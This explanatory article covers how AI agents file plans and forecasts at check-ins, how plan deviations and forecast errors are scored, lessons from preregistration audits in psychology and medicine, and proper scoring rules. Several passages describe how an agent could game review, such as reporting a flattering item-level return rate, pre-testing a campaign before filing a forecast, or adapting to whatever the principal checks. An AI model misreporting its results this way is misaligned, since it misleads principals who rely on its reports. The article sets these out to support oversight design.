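# Plans and forecasts stated in advance by AI agents, and how deviations from them are scored

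## What does an agent state at a check-in, and what is it later compared with?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to pursue a goal by taking actions such as searching the web, editing files, sending emails and paying invoices. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by six cyber security agencies from five countries, distinguishes agents from ordinary language models by their loosely specified objectives, autonomy and long-term plans. Many agents finish a job in minutes, but others run for weeks or months. According to a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the blockchain infrastructure company Stability Solutions keeps 26 agents working day and night across almost all of its functions.

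IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale, but people can review an agent's work at intervals instead. The principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. A check-in is a review at which the principal decides whether and how the agent continues. Some check-ins follow a schedule, and an event such as a sudden loss can trigger others. A period is the stretch of work between one check-in and the next.

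At each check-in, the principal can require the agent to state a plan and forecasts for the period ahead. The plan lists the actions the agent intends to take and the limits it will keep to. The forecasts give a probability or a range for what will result. At the next check-in, the principal compares both with the record.

### One cycle, from statement to statement

For example, an agent that runs a small online shop for a month might file a plan on day 1: change the packaging supplier, cut the price of the best-seller by 10% from day 15, and spend at most $2,000 on advertising. It might also file four forecasts. The first three are probabilities: 80% that the shop gets more than 1,000 orders if the price is cut, 90% that customers return under 5% of orders, and 70% that the agent has changed the supplier by day 15. The fourth is a 90% range of $1,500 to $2,000 for advertising spend, meaning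 that the agent sees a 90% chance of the true figure falling within it.

The principal reads the statement, asks questions and accepts it or sends it back. Once it is accepted, somebody other than the agent dates it and stores a copy that the agent cannot alter, because an agent that could edit the statement could change it to match its later actions. The six agencies similarly recommend that operators isolate agents in enclaves that have no write access to activity logs. Scientists take the same precaution when they preregister a study, recording its hypotheses and methods in a dated, unalterable form before seeing the data.

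After a check-in, the agent makes and discards many smaller plans. In *Lesson 6* of an online course on agents, Osmani describes the usual loop, in which the agent thinks, acts, observes the result, and thinks again, revising its working plan when a step fails or new information turns up. He separates four levels of planning, from the goal through sub-goals and tasks down to single steps. A statement at a check-in belongs at the middle levels. "Change the packaging supplier" is specific enough to check a month later. A list of every email the agent means to send to suppliers would soon be out of date, and "run the shop well" is too broad to be proved wrong.

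On day 10 the shop's costs rise and the agent cancels the price cut. It may record this as an amendment, which states the change, its date and the reason for it, while the original plan stays on file.

When the month ends, somebody gathers the results, preferably from sources the agent does not write itself, such as the order database, the returns log and the advertising platform's invoices. This also fits the agencies' guidance, which recommends several independent monitoring systems that check an agent's own reports against system logs. The principal compares the results with the frozen statement and decides whether the agent continues, and on what terms. If it continues, the agent files a statement for the next month.

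### Plan deviation and forecast error

The comparison for the shop comes out as follows.

| What the agent stated on day 1 | Part of the statement | What happened | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change packaging supplier | Plan | The agent changed supplier on day 12 | Plan kept |
| Cut the best-seller's price by 10% from day 15 | Plan | The agent cancelled the cut on day 10, after a cost rise | Plan deviation |
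| Spend at most $2,000 on advertising | Plan (a limit) | The agent spent $2,300 | Plan deviation: $300 over the limit |
| More than 1,000 orders, given the price cut (80%) | Forecast | 1,100 orders, without the price cut | The condition was not met |
| Under 5% of orders returned (90%) | Forecast | Customers returned 7% | The event did not happen |
| Supplier changed by day 15 (70%) | Forecast | Day 12 | The event happened |
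| Advertising spend between $1,500 and $2,000 (90% range) | Forecast | $2,300 | Outside the range |

A plan deviation is a difference between what the agent said it would do and what it did. A forecast error is the gap between a predicted outcome and the actual one. Either can occur without the other. An agent may follow its whole plan in a month when sales collapse unexpectedly, or abandon the plan in the first week and still reach every figure it forecast.

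The returns row shows why a principal needs both the plan and the forecast. The agent changed the supplier as promised, so a reviewer who looked only at the plan would find nothing wrong. But customers returned about 77 of 1,100 parcels, when the agent had been 90% confident of fewer than 55. The principal can see from this that the returns are worth investigating, but not why they were high. The new packaging may protect the goods less well, or the miss may be chance, since even a well-judged 90% forecast fails one time in ten.

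Advertising appears twice because the agent both promised a spending ceiling and predicted a range. The $2,300 it spent was over the ceiling and outside the range. Judging the agent's conduct requires knowing who agreed to the extra $300. The missed range shows poor foresight, even about a sum that the agent largely controlled.

The orders row is the easiest to misread. The agent forecast more than 1,000 orders for a month with a price cut. The shop took 1,100 orders, but there was no price cut that month, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the forecast. A principal who marks the row correct gives the agent credit it hasn't earned. If the agent had also forecast orders at the old price, the principal could have compared that forecast with the result.

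### Forward statements and status reports

Most reports that agents write list what the agent did and often grade it. These status reports are useful, but the agent chooses how to measure success after it knows the results. For example, an agent running a shop could open its monthly report with its 1,100 orders and mention the returns only in a footnote.

*Strategic Reviews for Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), by an autonomous agent that blogs as timetobuildbob, describes the reviews the agent holds every Friday and, at greater length, on the last Friday of the month. The agent stores them under version control, so earlier reviews stay available. Much of each review covers past work. The agent rates its progress toward each of seven goals as strong, stable or in need of work, and in November it credited itself with "100% productivity" without having filed anything in advance that defined that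 figure.

The reviews also contain plans. For December, the agent planned to spend four to five hours a week making its projects better known, and anyone with access to its logs could check in January whether it had. The plan contains no forecast, however. The agent's stated goal is to be a recognised thought leader among AI agents, with no date, number or probability attached. If it put in the hours and nobody noticed, no statement in its files would turn out to be false. A forecast such as a 60% chance that its blog would double its readership by the end of January could have been compared with the result.

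### What the principal gains

A principal who reads a forecast on day 1 can object to a consequence before it occurs. The principal can use the forecast to question the plan to cut the best-seller's price, which sounds harmless by itself, by asking whether a little over 1,000 orders would pay for the discount or whether the shop would probably have reached that number anyway. The agent's 90% range for advertising spending stops at $2,000. That leaves a 10% chance that spending falls above or below the range, and part of that chance may lie above the agent's own spending limit. The principal could take a minute on day 1 to ask why there is any chance of breaking a limit that the agent controls.

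The second benefit comes after the month ends, when the written forecast keeps the agent, and any principal who was fond of the plan, from misremembering what the agent expected. Once returns stand at 7%, they could easily find reasons to have expected that figure, such as a new supplier, a busy season or fussy customers, and some of those reasons may be true. But the agent wrote "under 5%" and "90%" before the month began.

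These gains take up human attention, and reviewers who tire of long requests begin to approve them without careful reading. IMDA therefore advises organisations to keep approval requests short and to track how often reviewers reject or modify what an agent does, because a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. A reviewer can manage seven lines about a shop but would probably not read seventy, and a forecast that nobody reads on day 1 loses its first use, though not its second.

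### Current practice

Coding tools come closest to the first half of the cycle. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which it reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the tool blocks edits to the source code until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. The user can approve the plan, send it back with comments, or rewrite it in a text editor. *Agent mode and Plan mode*, from the data company Snowflake, describes a similar read-only mode meant to produce a structured plan for review before the agent writes any code. OpenAI tells users of its coding agent, Codex, to ask for a plan first when a task is complex, ambiguous or hard to describe.

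These plans usually cover one task, and an approved plan does not have to be compared with anything later. Anthropic's training lesson *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* adds that comparison. The engineer asks what the change could break and which step carries the most risk, and keeps revising the plan until a colleague who never saw the conversation could carry it out. The engineer then commits the approved plan to the code repository as plan.md, and a later review checks the finished code against it. Anthropic suggests measuring plan deviation by how often the merged code still matches the committed plan.

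Engineers following the same lesson update plan.md whenever the work departs from it, in the same commit as the code. This keeps the file accurate, and the repository's history preserves the earlier version. But code that departed from the approved plan will match the updated one, so a reviewer who wants to count departures has to compare the code with the version the engineer first approved.

The lesson's sample plan is for a web panel that shows customers the status of their insurance claims. Under a heading for risks, the agent notes that an existing service accepts only 50 requests per second, so the panel must store some answers locally. Under a heading for proof, it lists a test that covers four claim states and a screenshot that must match an approved design. These conditions for calling the work finished are close to forecasts, since each will be either met or unmet, but the agent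 gives no probability of meeting them and doesn't estimate what the panel will do for customers or the company.

Official guidance covers more kinds of agent but describes the procedure less exactly. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by six agencies, recommends automatic checks that "flag discrepancies between stated intentions and observed behaviours". It also asks operators to compare an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before the agent acts. Both are checks for plan deviation. The guidance also recommends that humans approve high-impact actions beforehand, and that system designers or operators, never the agent, decide when approval is needed.

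IMDA suggests that organisations log an agent's plan and reasoning so that the user can verify them. For complex work, it considers it more productive for a person to edit the plan than just to accept or reject it. In one of its case studies, which resembles the shop's monthly cycle, a Hong Kong data privacy company called Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may allow and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that fall outside it. A similar control on the shop's advertising account would have blocked the last $300, but the returns would still have been unexpected.

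Anthropic's two descriptions of plan mode, the six agencies' guidance and the Australian government's standard for agents do not ask the agent to predict outcomes. The Australian standard, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle*, calls for human review at key stages to verify that outcomes "remain safe, accurate, and reliable", but not for a prior statement of what those outcomes should be.

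Two recommendations come close to covering an agent's forecasts. IMDA proposes that a request for approval include the risk of the action or a confidence score. Such a score might tell the principal how sure the agent is that an action is right, which is different from the chance that customers will return fewer than 5% of orders. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want risk assessments that classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. These assessments involve prediction, but the agencies assign them to the organisation that operates the agent and do not ask anyone to score the predictions once the results are in. A shop owner who followed all of this advice would receive a plan to approve and a record to check it against, but would still have to ask separately for the four forecasts.

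## What does preregistration in science show about plans stated in advance?

Hardly anyone has studied agents that file a plan and forecasts every month, but scientists have filed plans for years, and other scientists have compared those plans with the published results. *Preregistration in psychology*, a doctoral thesis (van den Akker, 2024), traces preregistration back to at least the 1950s. Psychologists adopted it widely only in the 2010s, after new studies had failed to reproduce many of their field's important findings. Medicine started earlier, and its leading journals have required researchers to register clinical trials since 2005.

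### Choices made after seeing the data

A researcher running a study has to decide how many people to recruit, whose answers to discard and which statistical test to use. Several options are often defensible, and a researcher who chooses after looking at the data can easily, without noticing, pick the one that gives the hoped-for result.

*The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a biomedical researcher who predicts that a treatment will improve health, measures five health outcomes, sees a benefit in one, and then decides that this one was the most relevant to the prediction. If the treatment does nothing and each outcome has an independent 5% chance of appearing to improve by luck, the chance that at least one appears to improve is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Naming a single outcome beforehand would have kept the chance at 5%, but the published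 paper could look the same in either case.

Nosek and colleagues distinguish predictions from postdictions, which are explanations built from data already seen. Scientists need both, since new ideas often come from surprising data. But hindsight bias, the tendency to feel after learning a result that one would have expected it, can lead a researcher to report a postdiction as a prediction in good faith.

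Analyses specified in a preregistered plan count as tests of a prediction. The researcher may still report other findings, but labels them exploratory and ideally tests them in a new study. This distinction works only if the plan is specific enough to rule some choices out, and if the researcher either follows the plan or discloses the changes.

### How closely researchers keep to their plans

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined every article that the journal *Psychological Science* published with a "Preregistered" badge between February 2015 and November 2017. To earn the badge, authors declared that a plan was permanently available online, but the journal did not review the plan. The 23 articles came with 38 plans. The team set 11 of these aside before making any comparisons, because four were not clearly identifiable as the final plan and seven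 lacked basic details such as the sample size or the statistical analysis.

Two raters compared the remaining 27 studies with their plans on six points: hypothesis, variables, sample size, rules for excluding data, procedure and analysis. Two studies had no deviations, and one had deviations, all of them disclosed. The other 24 each had at least one deviation that was undisclosed or only partly disclosed. Such deviations were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the exclusion rules (12 studies), both of which researchers can easily adjust to improve a disappointing result.

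That does not mean the researchers were adjusting anything. When Claesen and colleagues wrote to them, some said that a journal's reviewers had asked for the change. Others had considered a step, such as removing duplicate IP addresses, too routine to mention. Some deviations were tiny. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited one extra by mistake, and disclosed it. The raters treated all deviations as equal and did not measure whether any changed a conclusion. The sample is also small and comes from one journal, at a time when preregistration was new to most psychologists.

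Later studies suggest the problem was wider than that journal. In *The Potential of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024) checked whether someone could properly conduct each of 300 psychology studies from its plan alone, and whether the paper matched the plan. Plans often lacked methodological details, and undisclosed deviations were frequent. Researchers usually described their measures well and kept to them, but departed more from their plans for collecting data, excluding data and building statistical models. More comprehensive templates generally led to more usable plans.

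Experience seems to have helped less than the templates did. Van den Akker and colleagues found no difference between earlier and later plans, although a smaller review of gambling research found that plans became more specific and researchers followed them more closely between 2017 and 2020.

Studies also depart from their preregistered hypotheses. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) examined 459 preregistrations in *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* and found that 52% of studies left out at least one planned hypothesis and 57% added one. In 18%, researchers changed the direction of a predicted effect. The team expected the added and changed hypotheses to be statistically significant more often than the others, as they would be if researchers chose hypotheses based on the results, but did not find sufficient evidence of this. Some of the changes may have come from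 carelessness or a reviewer's request, but a reader who took an added hypothesis for a planned one was still misled.

The fullest count covers meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. Sandoval-Lentisco, Tortajada and colleagues (2025), in *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses*, identified 1,403 published in psychology journals in 2021. Only 382 had a preregistration that the team could open. The team drew 100 of these preregistrations at random and checked whether each one specified 23 decisions, such as which studies to include and how to handle missing data. The median plan covered 13. Every plan stated its objectives, but only four gave the formula for calculating effect sizes.

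All 100 meta-analyses deviated from their plans. The median was nine deviations, and the median for undisclosed deviations was eight. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues sorted the deviations into omissions (in the plan but missing from the article), additions (in the article but missing from the plan) and modifications (in both, but different). These categories also suit agents. A shop agent makes an omission if it never mentions a planned price cut that it cancelled, and an addition if it starts a loyalty scheme it never planned.

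Claesen and colleagues excluded the least detailed plans before counting. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues kept such plans and recorded an addition each time an article reported a decision that the plan had left open. The two counts therefore don't show that researchers who write meta-analyses are less disciplined than the early adopters in *Psychological Science*.

### An audit of medical trials

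Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked trials as they were published and tried to get errors corrected, whereas the studies above all looked back at earlier papers. The team assessed every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015, comparing the outcomes researchers had said they would measure with those they reported. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, reporting guidelines that allow researchers to change a trial's outcomes if they declare and explain the change in the paper. The team therefore counted declared changes as correct.

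Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that broke the guidelines. Researchers had correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes, which are the main basis for judging a treatment, and 55% of the secondary ones. They had also added 365 outcomes without declaring them, an average of more than five per trial.

The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days, and the other two journals published all of theirs, at least online.

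The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare the article with the registration and the protocol. This comparison had taken Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. The journal also blamed a lack of space for missing outcomes, although its articles included an average of about three undeclared new ones. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", since planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones. That is true, but the guidelines already allow researchers to change outcomes if they declare the changes.

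The researchers who had run the trials were not much more forthcoming. A companion paper, also titled *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019), analysed replies from 20 research teams. Only eight clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy, and only one of the 58 trials received a correction. Some teams answered that they had no motive to manipulate their findings, or that the main result would have been the same. Three said they should have updated the registry to match what they had reported, which would have hidden the discrepancy and defeated the purpose of registration.

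This account of the dispute comes from one side, but the team published its coding sheets and correspondence. Researchers and editors who had strong reason to look for mistakes in them found two genuine ones among 756 discrepancies.

### Whether preregistration changes the results

Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. They did not find fewer positive results or smaller effects in the preregistered studies, though both would be expected if filing a plan stopped researchers from fishing for results. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, about 960 on average against 537. However, the researchers chose whether to preregister, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

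Earlier comparisons, which Vaccaro (2026) cites in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, did find smaller effects and more null results in preregistered studies, so how preregistration affects researchers' behaviour is still disputed. Its benefit to anyone checking a study against its plan is easier to establish, since without the plans nobody could have counted the deviations.

### Preregistration for people who experiment on AI

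Vaccaro's paper is about researchers who use language models as experimental subjects, for example by having them play economic games. Despite its title, it does not propose that AI agents file plans. These researchers can reword the prompt, switch models or change the rule for discarding odd answers, then rerun the experiment in seconds for pennies. To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro simulated anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a researcher could have reported almost any effect by choosing a single version.

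Vaccaro therefore wants experimenters to register the exact models, prompts, exclusion rules and analyses before they collect data. The plan binds the experimenter rather than the agent being studied. In a company's experiment on whether shop agents keep their promises, for example, the researchers would preregister the experiment, and the agents' monthly statements would be part of the data.

Two of the proposal's details would still be useful in those monthly statements. One is the staged plan, in which the researcher writes down in advance how early results will change later steps. In Vaccaro's example, the researcher gives the model 500 more tokens (small units of text) of context if its accuracy in a pilot is below 20%, and switches to harder questions if it is above 90%. The shop's agent could have written on day 1 that it would cancel the price cut if costs rose by more than a stated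 amount, so that cancelling on day 10 would have been part of the plan.

A common objection to preregistration is that a researcher can try many versions in private and preregister only the one that worked. To address this, Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose their pilot tests. They could lie, but shared outputs and code would make lying riskier. An agent could similarly start an advertising campaign two days before the check-in, watch the orders arrive, and then file a confident forecast about the campaign. To rule this out, a principal has to check the logs from before the filing date as well as after it.

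### What carries over to an agent's plans

Studies of preregistration give a principal good reason to reject vague plans on day 1. When a plan was too loose to contradict the paper, Claesen and colleagues gave the authors the benefit of the doubt, which they admitted was unfair to authors who had been more precise. In the review of gambling research, the raters lacked the information to decide 40.6% of their scores. If a principal only counts deviations, an agent will look more reliable the less it commits to. The principal can avoid this by using separate counts for the lines the agent kept and the lines nobody could check.

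Wording also changes between plan and report. Claesen and colleagues found "racial prejudice" in a plan and "racial bias" in the article, which may mean the same thing. They also found "located in the US" and "US citizen", which mean different things. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* insisted that the report of a hepatitis C trial included a promised result for week four. According to Goldacre and colleagues, the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

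An agent could switch measures in its report in the same way. It forecast that the shop's customers would return under 5% of orders, and they returned 7%. If each order held two items and customers sent back only one item from each returned order, they returned 3.5% of the items. The agent could then truthfully report "a return rate of 3.5%" and appear to have met its forecast.

Deviations are also harder to score when a plan has several versions. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues found more than one version of the plan for 62 of the 100 meta-analyses, and in 35 of those cases the meta-analysts had updated the plan after finishing the study or submitting it to a journal. The raters had to choose which version to score against, a choice that a principal can avoid by keeping a single frozen statement on file.

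But even a well-kept registry deters little if nobody checks it. The medical researchers had registered their trials publicly, under guidelines their journals endorsed, and 87% of the trials still had discrepancies. It also matters who does the checking. Journal editors were judging articles they had already accepted, and a manager who approved an agent's plan or argued for deploying the agent may be just as reluctant to find fault with the result.

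One difference that helps the principal is that agents report more often than researchers. A psychologist registers a study once and may never hear from anyone who has checked it. An agent that files a statement every month gets a response within weeks, and after a year the principal has twelve statements to compare. If the agent drops the same kind of task each time, the principal will be able to see the pattern. However, the agent might also adapt to whatever the principal tends to check, a risk that depends on how the principal scores the agent.

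Researchers' plans and agents' plans also serve different purposes. A researcher is testing a claim, and changing the plan after seeing the data can spoil the test, although scientists disagree about how often it does. An agent is trying to bring about a result, and adjusting to new information is part of its job. Few shop owners would want an agent to go through with a price cut after higher costs had made it unprofitable. Selective reporting has little bearing on that decision, but it matters when the agent reports on the month, because an agent with five possible measures of success can pick the most flattering one as easily as a biomedical researcher can. The case for preregistration therefore applies more directly to an agent's forecasts and measures of success than to its list of intended actions.

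A researcher is also supposed to leave the outcome alone, whereas an agent can work to make its own forecast come true. An agent's accurate forecast may therefore reflect that work as well as skill at predicting.

Comparing plans with actions should take much less work for agents. At least three people checked each medical trial, and Goldacre and colleagues decided not to continue past the first six weeks, partly because of the workload. A program can compare an agent's advertising invoices with a $2,000 ceiling in a moment, every day if necessary. Other lines of a plan will still need judgement. Even with a detailed coding form, the two people rating each meta-analysis agreed on some items only 76% of the time. Software would have the same difficulty judging whether an agent had followed the line "change the packaging supplier" if it had moved only half its orders to a new firm.

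## How is a forecast written so that it can be scored?

An agent's forecast that "sales should improve" is hard to prove wrong. "Sales" could mean orders, revenue or profit, and the comparison could be with last month or the same month last year. "Should" could mean a 55% chance or a 95% chance. Without a deadline, the agent can respond to any bad figure by saying that the improvement is still to come.

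To be scorable, a forecast needs a defined event or quantity, a deadline, a named source that settles what happened, a probability or a range, and the actions it assumes. The shop's agent could rewrite its remark about sales like this:

> If the agent cuts the best-seller's price by 10% from day 15, there is an 80% chance that customers place more than 1,000 orders between 00:00 UTC on day 1 and 24:00 UTC on day 30. The count comes from the order database and excludes orders cancelled before dispatch. If the database is unavailable, the count comes from the payment provider's monthly statement.

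### Definitions, sources and assumed actions

*Question writing and submission guidelines*, from Metaculus, one of the leading forecasting platforms, asks question writers to imagine handing their question to a clairvoyant who has seen the whole future. If the clairvoyant might still be unable to answer, the wording fails. A question about whether two countries will be "at war" can fail this way because countries now seldom declare war. A question about the number of orders in a database passes because the clairvoyant could easily count them.

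A forecast with loose terms can be hard to score years later. Rethink Priorities' *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling a cultured animal product for less than $100. By late 2021 it was unclear what "regularly sell" or even "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to decide. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from a company that builds forecasting agents, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Expanding could mean that the robotaxi firm issues a press release, gets a testing permit or carries a paying passenger, and these may be months apart. The shop agent's forecast that it would change supplier by day 15 has the same fault. It should have specified whether the change meant signing the contract, sending the first parcel in the new packaging or sending the last one in the old.

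Naming the source that will settle a forecast prevents most arguments about the outcome, but the source's answer has to reflect what the principal cares about. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the official answer was "no".

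The data source needed to settle a forecast can also disappear. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions about world events and settle them months later. An expert who checked 100 of them found three that nobody could settle, all for lack of data. In one case, a US government shutdown had halted data collection. The team estimates that about 4% of its questions need cancelling, against a historical rate of about 8% at Metaculus. A principal should therefore expect that an occasional forecast can't be scored, and should name a second source for the important ones.

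Metaculus does not let people decide the answers to questions they wrote, and an agent shouldn't settle its own forecasts either. Settling a forecast takes little work. The expert in the study by Bosse and colleagues needed an average of 13 minutes per question, and counting a shop's orders takes one database query.

Bosse and colleagues told their agents to choose thresholds that made the answer as uncertain as possible, because easy questions do not separate good forecasters from bad ones. A principal also needs the threshold to be relevant to the decision. If the discount pays for itself only above 1,200 orders, a forecast with a threshold of 1,000 can be well worded and correct without helping anyone decide whether to cut the price.

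A forecast needs to state the actions it assumes because the response to a forecast can change the result. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads a government to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low and makes the forecast wrong. Separate forecasts for cases with and without distancing could both be right. If the shop's agent forecasts orders with and without the price cut, the difference between the two forecasts shows on day 1 how much the agent expects the discount to change orders.

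### Costs and unwanted effects

An agent that chooses what to forecast can choose only the outcomes it expects to go well. For example, a shop's price cut will probably bring in orders, but it may also reduce the profit on each sale, empty the warehouse and annoy customers who paid full price the week before. If the agent forecasts only orders, revenue and new subscribers, it could be right about all three even if the shop loses money that month.

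The principal can prevent this by keeping a standing list of subjects that every statement must cover, such as spending, returns, complaints, refunds and safety incidents. The agent can add others. The list also stops the agent from leaving out returns in a month when it expects them to rise, the way medical researchers in the COMPare audit could leave out outcomes they had promised to report.

Agents expect many unwanted effects not to happen, and forecasts of this kind are harder to settle. Bosse and colleagues found that some of the most difficult questions required proof that an obscure event had *not* occurred. A United States attack on Greenland would be widely reported, but a search that finds nothing doesn't show that an agency added no names to a sanctions list. "No customer data will leak" is hard to score for the same reason, because a leak may go unnoticed. "The security firm's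 scan on day 30 will find no customer records exposed" is narrower, but it can be scored from the scan's results.

### The scoring formulas

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier with first looking, in 1950, for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. His score applies to events that either happen or don't. If *p* is the stated probability, and *y* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then:

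**Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²**

It runs from 0 for a certain forecast that comes true to 1 for a certain forecast that fails. Saying 50% always scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score looks at the probability the agent gave to what actually happened:

**Logarithmic score = −ln(*p*) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not**

For a range, the interval score adds its width to a penalty for missing. If the range runs from *l* to *u*, and the agent sees a chance of α that the result falls outside it, split equally between the two sides, then:

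**Interval score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × the distance by which the result misses the range**

Lower is better for all three. Some authors reverse the signs, so it is worth checking before comparing published figures.

A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome does best by stating its true belief. For the Brier score, the proof takes two lines. Suppose the agent believes the event has probability *q* and states *p*. Its expected score is:

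*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on *p*, and the squared term is smallest when *p* = *q*, so the agent does best by stating what it believes.

The squaring is essential because it makes reporting its true belief the agent's best strategy. If the penalty were the plain difference between *p* and *y*, an agent that believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so it would do best to exaggerate its forecasts. Under the Brier score, the same agent expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

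The proof also treats *q* as fixed. Boeken and colleagues trace this to an assumption, made explicit in 1956, that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. An agent that runs the shop often can influence it, which changes what the score rewards.

The logarithmic score is also proper, but it becomes infinite if the agent gives 0% to something that then happens. An American flu forecasting contest avoided this by capping the penalty at 10, but the score was then no longer proper (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*). A principal can avoid infinite scores by accepting only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%.

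The interval score discourages both vague ranges and overconfident ones. A range wide enough to almost never miss is penalized for its width every month, while a narrow one gets a small penalty unless the result falls outside it. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared ranges that agents gave for their own computing costs with ranges from a statistical model trained on past runs. Before a task began, the agents' ranges were less than half as wide as the model's, but their average interval score was more than twice as bad because the true cost often fell outside them.

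Waghmare and Ziegel point out that the choice of scoring rule can determine which of two imperfect forecasters ranks higher, even with unlimited data. Bracher and colleagues show this with two invented forecasts, one centred on 60 cases and a narrower one centred on 80. When the true figure is 190, the logarithmic score ranks the first higher because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. A score built from several ranges ranks the second higher because its centre was closer to 190. A hospital manager ordering beds would probably also have preferred the second. The principal should therefore choose the rule on day 1.

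### Scoring the shop's month

Strictly, the orders forecast should not be scored, because it assumed a price cut that the agent cancelled. The table includes a score for it only to show the arithmetic, using the forecast as first filed and counting the 1,100 orders as a success.

| Forecast | Stated probability | Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 orders | 80% | Happened | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | 0.22 |
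| Under 5% of orders returned | 90% | Did not happen | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | 2.30 |
| Supplier changed by day 15 | 70% | Happened | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Mean | | | 0.313 | 0.96 |
| Always saying 50% | | | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The agent was right on two of its three forecasts but scored worse than a forecaster who said 50% to everything. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the returns forecast, where the agent was most confident. Without the orders forecast, its mean Brier score would be 0.45.

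The agent's 90% range for advertising was $1,500 to $2,000, and it spent $2,300. The range is $500 wide. Since α is 0.1, each dollar outside the range adds 20 to the score, so the score is 500 + 20 × 300 = 6,500. A range of $1,500 to $2,400 would have scored 900.

The score of 6,500 is in dollars, so the principal can't average it with the Brier scores or with an interval score for a number of parcels. The principal can compare it with the score of a simple alternative, such as a range based on the past year's advertising bills.

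### Calibration, discrimination and skill

A mean score combines several qualities that the principal may want to see separately. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is whether the agent gives higher probabilities to the events that happen. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that the agent gave a randomly chosen event that happened a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counted as half.

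Skill compares the agent with a baseline forecast, a simple rule that needs no insight:

**Skill = 1 − (agent's mean score ÷ baseline's mean score)**

A skill of 0 means the agent matched the baseline, and a negative skill means it did worse. The shop's agent has a skill of 1 − 0.313/0.25, or about −0.25, against a baseline of always forecasting 50%.

Suppose a shop meets seven in ten of its delivery deadlines. An agent that says 70% before every deadline is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't indicate which deadlines are likely to be missed, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.21, the same as a baseline that always forecasts the average, so its skill is zero.

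Another agent gives a probability of 10% before each deadline the shop goes on to meet, and 5% before each one it misses. It separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its probabilities are far too low. Its Brier score is about 0.57 and its skill is −1.7. A principal who noticed the pattern could still use the agent's forecasts by treating 5% as a warning that the shop would miss the deadline.

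An agent can also be well calibrated and discriminating but have no skill, if the baseline is good enough. It may correctly give a high chance of 1,000 orders in December and a low one in February, but the owner could have predicted the same from last year's sales figures. The baseline should therefore include whatever the principal already knows. Ouyang and colleagues used the median cost of past runs by the same model on the same kind of task as the baseline. A new shop might have to use figures from similar shops.

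With enough forecasts, the mean Brier score can be split into these parts. Bosse and colleagues grouped forecasts by stated probability into ten bins and used this formula:

**Mean Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty**

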